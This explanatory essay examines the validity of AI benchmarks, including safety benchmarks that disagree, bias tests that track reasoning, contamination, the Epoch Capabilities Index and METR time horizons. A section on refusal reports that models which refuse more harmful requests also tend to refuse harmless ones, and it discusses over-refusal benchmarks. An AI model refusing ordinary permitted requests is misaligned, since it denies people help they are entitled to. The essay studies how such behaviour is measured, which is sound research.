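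Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, came with only general definitions of a stereotype. The crowd workers who helped to make them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. If they disagreed, the score mixes several definitions in unknown proportions.

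Mathematics benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. The MATH paper describes its target as problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. People use both benchmarks as tests of mathematical reasoning. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, one of the tests may be faulty, or the two may measure different things that share a name. Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that when two tests disagree, the correlation alone can't show whether the fault lies in one of the tests or in the construct they are meant to measure.

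Skipping the definition also excludes many people who could discuss what should count as demeaning, including those affected, because they can't easily tell from a scoring program what the benchmark counts as demeaning. The review by Bean and colleagues showed that many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they are meant to measure.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues carried out the broadest check so far of whether benchmarks with similar names agree. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 questions from each. They gave 17 of the benchmarks one of four capability labels: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation. The other 39 got one of seven safety labels: refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal (refusing harmless ones), detection of unsafe content, ethics, privacy, bias or unsafe behaviour.

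They then left out eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored too close to the median one. On the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether models gave their answers in the expected format. One of these required a one-word reply, although 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". On those 52 questions, 47 models scored zero.

For the remaining 48 benchmarks, they compared the order in which each pair ranked the models. They used Spearman's correlation, which, when there are no ties, is:

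ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d₁ is the difference between the first model's ranks on the two benchmarks. If one benchmark ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, each difference is 1 or −1 and ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders.

A second method looked at single questions on the 37 benchmarks that had suitable right-or-wrong data. It used item response theory, a family of statistical models from psychometrics, in its simplest form:

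P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

In this formula, b is the difficulty of the question and θ is the model's latent trait, an unobserved quantity inferred from its right and wrong answers. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single trait per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each benchmark. If separate traits predict the hidden results much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

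The predictions are scored by how often a correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The table gives the average improvement in this score from using separate traits.

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
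| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Weak agreement on safety, weak separation of abilities

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among tests of refusal, bias and detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a developer could make a model look better or worse by choosing a different test with the same label. The question-level results support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than the rankings because the difference between 0.012 and 0.032 is small on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

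Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with each other, and one trait predicted answers to both kinds of test about as well as two traits did. Only summarisation tests were distinct from the others. A high score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model is better at reasoning in particular, rather than at tests in general.

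But this does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In a group ranging from small children to professors, tests of vocabulary and arithmetic would also rank people in nearly the same order, even though the two skills differ. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the influence of a general factor, a single ability that might raise scores on many tests. They may have blurred the distinction further by limiting models to five tokens (words or parts of words) on multiple-choice questions, which left no room to write out any reasoning.

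The result for refusal and over-refusal is also hard to interpret. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they did well on refusal tests and badly on over-refusal tests. A single tendency to refuse would produce this pattern, although Desai and colleagues treat refusal and over-refusal as two concepts that the benchmarks successfully distinguish. The figure of 0.062 may be large partly because the one-trait method can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. The two kinds of test are still useful together, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks on refusal tests alone.

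Scores on some safety tests seem to track general capability. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. They called their paper "Safetywashing" because a developer could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern across a wider range of concepts. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another.

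What a correlation between capability and benchmark score means depends on the test. ETHICS, one of the benchmarks, is meant to assess basic knowledge of ethics, and a more capable model should know more about ethics, as about other subjects. Its higher score doesn't show that it also behaves better. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe. One of these benchmarks, WMDP, consists of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model that knows more gives more correct answers, which count against it.

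WMDP also shows how a single score can mix capability with propensity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. A reader who saw only the total could not tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or declined to share it.

### When the format matters more than the concept

Psychologists know that two tests can agree because they use the same method. A shy person may score low on questionnaires about both confidence and friendliness because of how they fill in questionnaires. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods, so that researchers could compare the influence of trait and method. Desai and colleagues looked for similar effects in benchmarks.

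One study tried to predict how strongly pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests would agree, based on whether the two tests shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, short answers that a program matches, or free answers that an AI judge marks). Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, and sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When the study divided formats only by whether they used an AI judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

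These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the effect of using an AI judge is hard to separate from the effect of testing refusal. In this group, AI judges marked only refusal tests, and all but one of the refusal tests used a judge. The exception was a multiple-choice test whose ranking resembled those of other multiple-choice tests, but that is only one test. Reasoning and comprehension tests, which had no judges, may also agree because both depend on general ability rather than because of their format.

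A comparison within the bias tests is more convincing. Desai and colleagues found that the gender and race parts of a single test agreed better with each other than two different tests of gender bias did, so the test's design influenced the ranking more than the group it was about. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as separate concepts, the two gender tests should have agreed better.

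### Why a bias test can track reasoning

One BBQ question is "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The choices are John, Maria and "not answerable". The correct answer is "not answerable" because the text has no information about either person's strength. A model might choose John because it associates strength with men, or because it failed to detect that the information is missing.

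Suppose two models each answer 100 questions of this kind. The first is unbiased but careless. It detects the missing information in 60 questions and guesses on the other 40, choosing the stereotyped answer 20 times and the other person 20 times. The second is strongly biased but careful. It detects the missing information in 95 questions and chooses the stereotyped answer in the other five.

| | Accuracy | Share of errors that fit the stereotype |
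|---|---|---|
| Careless, unbiased model | 60% | 50% |
| Careful, biased model | 95% | 100% |

The biased model scores far higher on accuracy. It does give fewer stereotyped answers on these questions, which has some value, but its bias could still appear in a task with no correct answer, such as inventing characters for a story. Although BBQ also has a separate bias score, Desai and colleagues found that developers report accuracy more often, and that accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

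To test whether BBQ's label was wrong, they took its average correlation with reasoning tests, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias tests. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Part of this difference may arise because the bias tests have so little in common, which makes BBQ's average correlation with them easy to exceed. For OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, however, the same comparison clearly favoured the existing label over every capability concept they tried.

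Another test in the study, DecodingTrust-Fair, gives a model facts about a person, including race and gender, and has it predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how much the predictions differ between groups. A model that has more information about real income inequalities may predict larger differences and so appear less fair. Whether it should use that information depends on what fairness means, which a correlation can't determine.

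### High scores from memory

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model has seen it before, a problem called contamination. This happens easily because models learn from huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. Messick described the same problem in tests of people, where a reading test is too easy for someone who already knows the passage, and a musician may seem to sight-read well because the piece is familiar.

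Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark copied from a popular tutorial site. The models that score highest are those that trained on the site. Scores barely change on a rerun and every internal check looks good, but they differ between models because some remember the solutions. By the causal definition, the benchmark is not a valid measure of coding ability.

Contamination can also place a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems it has never seen, and it has memorized the answers to 200 of a benchmark's 500 problems. If it solves 60% of the other 300, it gets 380 right, or 76%. A better model that solves 70% of unseen problems scores only 70% if none of the benchmark was in its training data.

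Adding more problems from the same site would make the scores more precise without making them more valid. Comparing the results with a second benchmark might not help either, because two benchmarks from the same site would tend to agree whether or not they were valid. The usual remedy is to write new problems, as researchers did for GSM8K.

Practice for a test is not always a problem, because it can improve the ability the test is meant to measure. According to Cronbach and Meehl, if coaching for an intelligence test also helps pupils with their schoolwork, the higher scores reflect a real gain, but if it helps only with the test, the test is a poor measure. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of mathematics problems may have become better at mathematics. Its results on unfamiliar kinds of problem would show whether it has.

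Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can change what a model learns and see how its scores change. For example, a developer could train two copies of a small model, one with the benchmark in its training data and one without, and compare their scores. Such an experiment tests causes directly, while correlations between finished models can fit several explanations equally well.

### When disagreement is not a fault

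Tests of the same concept do not always have to agree. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs, including heart rate, breathing and muscle tone. The signs need not rise and fall together for the total to be useful, because each reflects a different aspect of the baby's condition. Safety may also be made up of distinct properties. A model that refuses to help with weapons may still repeat stereotypes, and an evaluator would want to know about both.

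This is a good reason not to treat every low correlation as a sign of a bad benchmark, and Desai and colleagues do not. But it only partly defends current practice. People who use the Apgar score know which five signs it includes and how to combine them, whereas most of the safety benchmarks in the study were separate projects, not designed as parts of a whole. If "refusal" has several parts, evaluators need to name them and either report them separately or explain how they add up. Otherwise, users may assume that a model that passes one test of refusal would pass the rest.

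A more practical objection is that a test doesn't have to measure any single property to be useful. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who finds that a test with wooden blocks predicts which applicants will do well. The employer doesn't care about blocks and doesn't need a theory of what the test measures. A company choosing a model for customer service could treat a benchmark the same way if it had records showing that models with higher scores drew fewer complaints.

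The employer can rely on the blocks because there are records of how earlier applicants went on to do the job. Without such records, or when the job changes, someone has to explain why the old scores should still apply, and that usually means returning to a construct. Cronbach and Meehl make this point about counsellors, who often have to predict how a person will behave in a situation no study has covered. Safety evaluators are often in the same position with a new model, particularly when the outcome they want to predict has never happened.

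Salaudeen and colleagues suggest making narrower claims from benchmark scores. An olympiad score that fails as a measure of reasoning can still support a claim about similar mathematics problems, and a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was tested. By that standard, high accuracy on BBQ shows that a model usually notices when a short text doesn't answer a question about people. A developer who wants to say that the model is unbiased needs other evidence, starting with whether its mistakes tend to follow stereotypes.

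## Can many scores be combined into one number for capability?

Narrow claims about single benchmarks are easy to defend, but they don't help compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The newer model would get nearly everything right on the older model's tests, and the older model has often not been run on the newer tests. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A capability index is meant to make such comparisons possible by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model.

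A plain average of test scores doesn't measure capability reliably, because tests differ in difficulty. If one model scores 80% on school arithmetic and another scores 40% on research mathematics, the first has the higher average but is probably the weaker model.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Educators had the same problem with students who sat different exams. They dealt with it through item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Desai and colleagues used its simplest form, in which questions differ only in difficulty. A common version adds a slope:

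P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As in the simpler version, θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, while exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The slope, a, measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes the difficulty. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 1. A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, whatever the slope. A model with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance if the slope is 1, and an 88% chance if the slope is 2. A question with a steep slope is therefore good for separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty. It is little help in separating models far above that difficulty, because nearly all of them pass, or models far below it, because nearly all of them fail.

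The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that when all slopes are equal, this is the formula behind Elo ratings in chess, with questions in place of opponents.

The same formula can link models that have no test in common. Take three models and two benchmarks, and treat each benchmark as if it were one big question with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
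|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not taken | 50% |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's score of 50% on it means that its ability is also 0. The middle model scored 88%, which gives it an ability of 2. It scored only 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3, one unit above the model's ability. The new model scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is 3, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy one. The comparison between the old and new models depends entirely on the middle model. If the middle model had scored 50% on the hard benchmark, the new model's estimated ability would be 2.

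### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI does this on a larger scale in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which gives each model one capability number, like a chess player's rating, and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Epoch collects scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It treats each benchmark as a single item and estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once, looking for values that would make the observed scores likely. The resulting numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

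Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

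In November 2026 Stewart and two colleagues reported a new record of 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. By the formula, a model at that level should score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI can barely distinguish it from a better one. *A benchmark is a sensor* calls this a loss of sensitivity. One more point of ECI adds about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI when the score is near 50%, but only about 1 when it is near 95%, where small errors in the score therefore become large errors in the estimate of capability.

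### The November 2026 revision

Epoch used to choose the values that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. In November 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) replaced this method with a Bayesian model, which starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data. Epoch now publishes the average of the remaining range for each AI model, along with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold.

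Partly to let people compare models directly, the computer produces thousands of plausible solutions, each with a capability score for every model. Anyone who has these solutions can count how often one model scores higher than another. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because Epoch fixes their scores, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to those two.

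The revision also changed how the index treats noise. Each benchmark now has its own noise level, and the expected spread shrinks towards the ends of the scale:

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. If σ is 10 percentage points, the spread is 10 points for a model expected to score 50% and 6 points for one expected to score 90%.

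This made perfect scores harder to handle, because the beta distribution that Epoch uses for the noise can't produce exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch therefore changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9% before it fits the model. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the results depend on this choice. They do because the formula for the beta distribution uses a score's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the share right and the share wrong. In log-odds, 99% and 99.9% are as far apart as 50% and 91%, whereas under the old method they differed by less than one percentage point.

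The data can't show which replacement is right, because a model that answers each question correctly with 99% probability will still get a perfect score on a 100-question test 37% of the time. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99% puts a model 22 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 33 points above. The model's other scores pull the estimate back towards the level they imply, but the newest models, which people most want to compare, have the most near-perfect scores.

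### Leaked tests and missing scores

The formula gives each benchmark the same difficulty for every model. Contamination breaks this assumption by making a benchmark easier for some models than for others. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate their models. There is some evidence that developers of models anyone can download do this more often, in which case the index understates how far those models trail the best closed models.

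An AI agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through a task. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that an "ability" estimated from such scores belongs partly to the scaffold.

Missing scores can also bias the comparison between models, depending on why they are missing. Truong and Koyejo give the example of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that has grown over time. Results for 72 models on its 1,055 problems fill only 88.8% of the table, because some older models were tested on versions with 713 or 880 problems. These gaps need not cause bias, since the formula accounts for the difficulty of the problems each model was given. Bias can arise when a score is missing because of its value. If a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the four best results, the index cannot account for the other six.

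Epoch reduces the risk of selective reporting by running its own tests and using leaderboards that publish results however well the model did. It also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model. These precautions are sensible, but they can't fully correct for selective reporting when a new model has few independent results.

### One ability or several?

An index that gives each model one number also assumes that one underlying ability drives performance. The usual evidence is that language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. People's scores on different kinds of mental tests show a similar pattern, which psychologists summarise with a general factor, g, that IQ scores estimate.

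But correlated scores can have more than one explanation. Suppose tests of mathematics, coding and reading all correlate with one another at 0.64. A single general ability that correlates at 0.8 with each test would produce this, because 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. So would three separate abilities that correlate at 0.79 with one another, each of which correlates at 0.9 with its own test, because 0.9 × 0.79 × 0.9 is also about 0.64. If a developer trains a model on mathematics and this improves a single general ability, coding should improve too, but it may not if the abilities are separate.

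With more tests of each kind, researchers could check for convergent and discriminant validity. They would still have to explain why the separate abilities go together. In language models, size is an obvious candidate, because larger models usually get more training and do better at almost everything.

Ryan Kearns examines this problem in a February 2026 thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Psychologists use factor models to infer hidden abilities from correlations between test scores. These models do not account for a language model's size, and when researchers apply them to language models, they tend to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects size. Computer scientists' scaling laws do include size, but Kearns argues that methods based on them do not account for measurement error and so fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

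Kearns's structured capabilities model combines factor models with the scaling-law approach. It assumes that a model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some error. When Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the dominant factor disappeared. The structured capabilities model also did better than factor models on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

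This is good evidence that researchers can recover more specific abilities once they account for model size, but weaker evidence against general ability. If larger models are better at nearly everything, size may be a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation for it. Researchers using this method also need to know each model's size, which developers of leading commercial models often keep secret.

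*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four abilities instead of one and includes human test-takers alongside the models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single number can reproduce both patterns. Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one, although some of the gain probably comes from differences between people and models rather than among models.

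The extra detail was hard to estimate. Only 6% of the table had scores, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers got the same set each time only after assuming that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six while fitting the scores equally well. The best models had probably passed the average person on abstract puzzles in six runs, but hadn't in the other four.

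### Separate scores for mathematics and software

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which show where a single general score falls short. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the benchmarks in one domain. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model did as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general score of 170.

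| Model | General | Software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

These figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics. Someone choosing a model for programming would therefore do better to ignore the general score. Differences of this size are also unstable. In October 2026, a newsletter by Stewart and a colleague gave Claude Fable 5.1 a general score of 166 instead of 164. Epoch fits all the scores together, so new results for other models can change a model's score.

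The general index is even less informative about subjects its benchmarks leave out. It includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to produce a separate cyber score.

The domain scores also can't show whether models have improved faster in mathematics than in software. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in each domain, so both indices rise by 20 points between those models however much each ability grew. The domain scores can still reveal a one-off jump, or a family of models whose score in a domain moves from below its general score to above it.

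### Why order is safer than speed

Many people use an index to judge how fast AI is improving, and some safety rules may depend on the answer, as a later section explains. But a claim about speed needs more than a ranking, because the gaps between scores must have a fixed meaning. They don't on an ordinal scale, where a higher number means only that there is more of something. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, is one where equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences in what is being measured.

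Consider three models, released a year apart, with abilities of 0, 1 and 2. Progress looks steady. Now replace each ability θ with exp(θ):

| Model | θ | exp(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 |
| Third | 2 | 7.39 |

On the new scale, the first step is 1.72 and the second is 4.67, or 2.7 times as large. Progress now seems to be accelerating, even though the models are the same.

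The second scale fits the test results exactly as well as the first. Write T for exp(θ) and B for exp(b). With a slope of 1, the item response formula becomes:

P(correct) = T / (T + B)

Either formula gives the third model a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1. Further testing can't show which scale is better, because both formulas give the same probability for every model and question. The models' ranking is also the same on both scales, but any claim about acceleration depends on which scale is used.

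Epoch describes its scale as linear, and says that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with ECI. When the index came out, for example, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they take humans. If that relationship holds, steady gains in ECI correspond to exponential growth in task length.

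*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even the linear scale comes from the choice of curve. Epoch assumes that every benchmark's scores follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. If a benchmark's real curve has another shape, equal gaps in ECI may not correspond to equal gaps in ability. Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics, drops the assumption of a shared shape, but it only ranks the test-takers.

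Moderate changes to the curve would probably not change the overall picture much. The post reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks. Finer claims, such as that progress sped up in mid-2024, are less secure. Models trained to reason at length arrived around then, but so did many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited those models. On average, the new benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the old ones. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the change in tests.

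The evidence is mixed. A set of mathematics benchmarks and a measure of task length showed acceleration, but WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, did not. The post's author calls the alternative explanation far from conclusive. A useful check would be to estimate each model's score using only benchmarks that were already public when that model was released.

Rankings can stay almost the same even when an estimated rate changes substantially. In Zhu (2026), dropping flagged benchmarks barely changed the rankings, whose agreement was 0.998 (1 means an identical order). But it changed a price index by 0.49 log points a year, or the estimated yearly price ratio by a factor of about 1.6.

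### What would justify one scale?

An argument for one scale has to come from outside the test results. One option is to give the unit a practical meaning. If all questions had a slope of 1, each extra unit of ability would multiply a model's odds of success by 2.72 on every question. An ECI point has no such constant effect because the slopes differ. One more point multiplies the odds by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI.

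Designers might be able to build a set of benchmarks with equal slopes, but the unit would still describe success on those benchmarks. If one person gets six out of ten in a mathematics test and another gets four, the first person's odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times the second's, but few people would conclude that the first is 2.25 times better at mathematics. This objection is weaker in chess, where being good is close to being likely to win.

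A scientific theory could also settle the matter. Early thermometers could rank things from cold to hot, and thermodynamics later gave physicists a reason to treat certain temperature intervals as equal. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence for AI. It would have to relate ability to other quantities by laws that are simple on one scale of ability but not on others.

The remaining option is to choose a scale to suit a purpose. A company that cares about the value of the work a model can do can measure that value in money and see how it changes with ECI. The post tentatively calls money the least bad measure. This seems reasonable for decisions about spending, but there would be no particular reason to treat the resulting scale as a measure of intelligence or danger.

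### The case for publishing individual answers

Human ability tests usually have far more data behind them than ECI does. The item bank for a human test may contain hundreds of questions, each with answers from thousands of people. ECI uses dozens of benchmarks and about 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. It also reduces each benchmark, which may contain thousands of questions, to a single average.

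Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, argue that researchers should publish each model's result on each question. Two models may both score 50% on a mathematics test, one by solving all the algebra and the other all the geometry. Their results on individual questions would show that the test involves more than one skill, but their averages would not.

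Individual answers can also expose bad questions. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. If a question suddenly becomes much easier than others that used to be equally hard, it may have leaked into training data. Jiang and colleagues point out that average accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has kept rising, but that averages alone can't show how much of the rise comes from contamination rather than real improvement. They have started OpenEval, a public collection of question-by-question results.

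Such data would let researchers test whether a benchmark measures one ability and whether its questions work in the same way for all models. Researchers still could not use it to decide between θ and exp(θ), because both scales also fit individual answers equally well. Publishing the data also increases the risk of contamination. Evaluators could limit that risk by releasing only which numbered questions each model got right, but outsiders could not then check whether a suspicious question was faulty or just hard.

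## Why is ability measured in hours of human work?

Most people understand the difference between a five-minute job and one that takes a day, but few could say what one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed measuring AI ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%.

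Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a measure that would outlast individual benchmarks and cover leading models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those of 2025. Evaluators can extend a scale in hours for as long as they can add longer tasks. Task length also seemed to be the main limit on AI agents. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents had more trouble with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

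### From working time to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each one. Their lengths run from a second to about 30 hours:

| Typical human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
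| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data to a new format, and write a script to do it |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster |

METR timed skilled people as they attempted most of the tasks. The contractors who did the longer tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The researchers used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They had to estimate the human time for 21 tasks themselves.

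A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits working times because they tend to differ by ratios, and it also predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did. For the seven machine-learning research tasks, METR instead fixed the length at eight hours, and a model passed a task by matching the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on it.

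Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, using a scaffold that let it run commands. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

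METR's formula is close to the item response formula behind the Epoch index, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the models' results. This lets METR calculate each model's horizon without using other models' results, but METR has to assume that a task's difficulty for a model depends on how long the task takes a person.

With this method, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Between those two releases, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

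### Why 50%?

Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope β of 0.7 per doubling. The formula gives these predictions:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing that by 0.7 gives almost exactly 2. The 80% horizon is therefore 4 hours halved twice, or about 1 hour. In the real data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

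Someone deciding whether to hand work over to an AI might prefer a 99% horizon, which is two and a half minutes in the table. But that figure is extremely sensitive to small errors in the measured success rate. Mistaking a 98% success rate for 99% changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two, while mistaking 49% for 50% at the 4-hour mark changes it by about 4%.

About nine months after the paper, METR published a note in which one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. The audits of other benchmarks found fault rates well above 2%.

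METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days. This is weaker support than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. According to the note, if a model improves on its hardest tasks, the curve can flatten and lower its 80% horizon, even though the model has not become worse at anything.

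A model's chance of success can also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its latest measurements, gives the example of GPT-5 when its horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

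The horizon measures how hard a task an AI can do, though many readers take it to be how long the AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row does not give a model a 1,000-hour horizon. METR counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work.

### When human time is a poor guide to difficulty

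Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates, a close fit for such a varied set. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord took the clear trend as a sign that METR was measuring something real, and he liked having a common unit for very different kinds of work. He also noted that human time can be a very poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. AI systems fail at some simple spatial reasoning problems that people solve in moments, but can quickly do other work that would take people an extremely long time.

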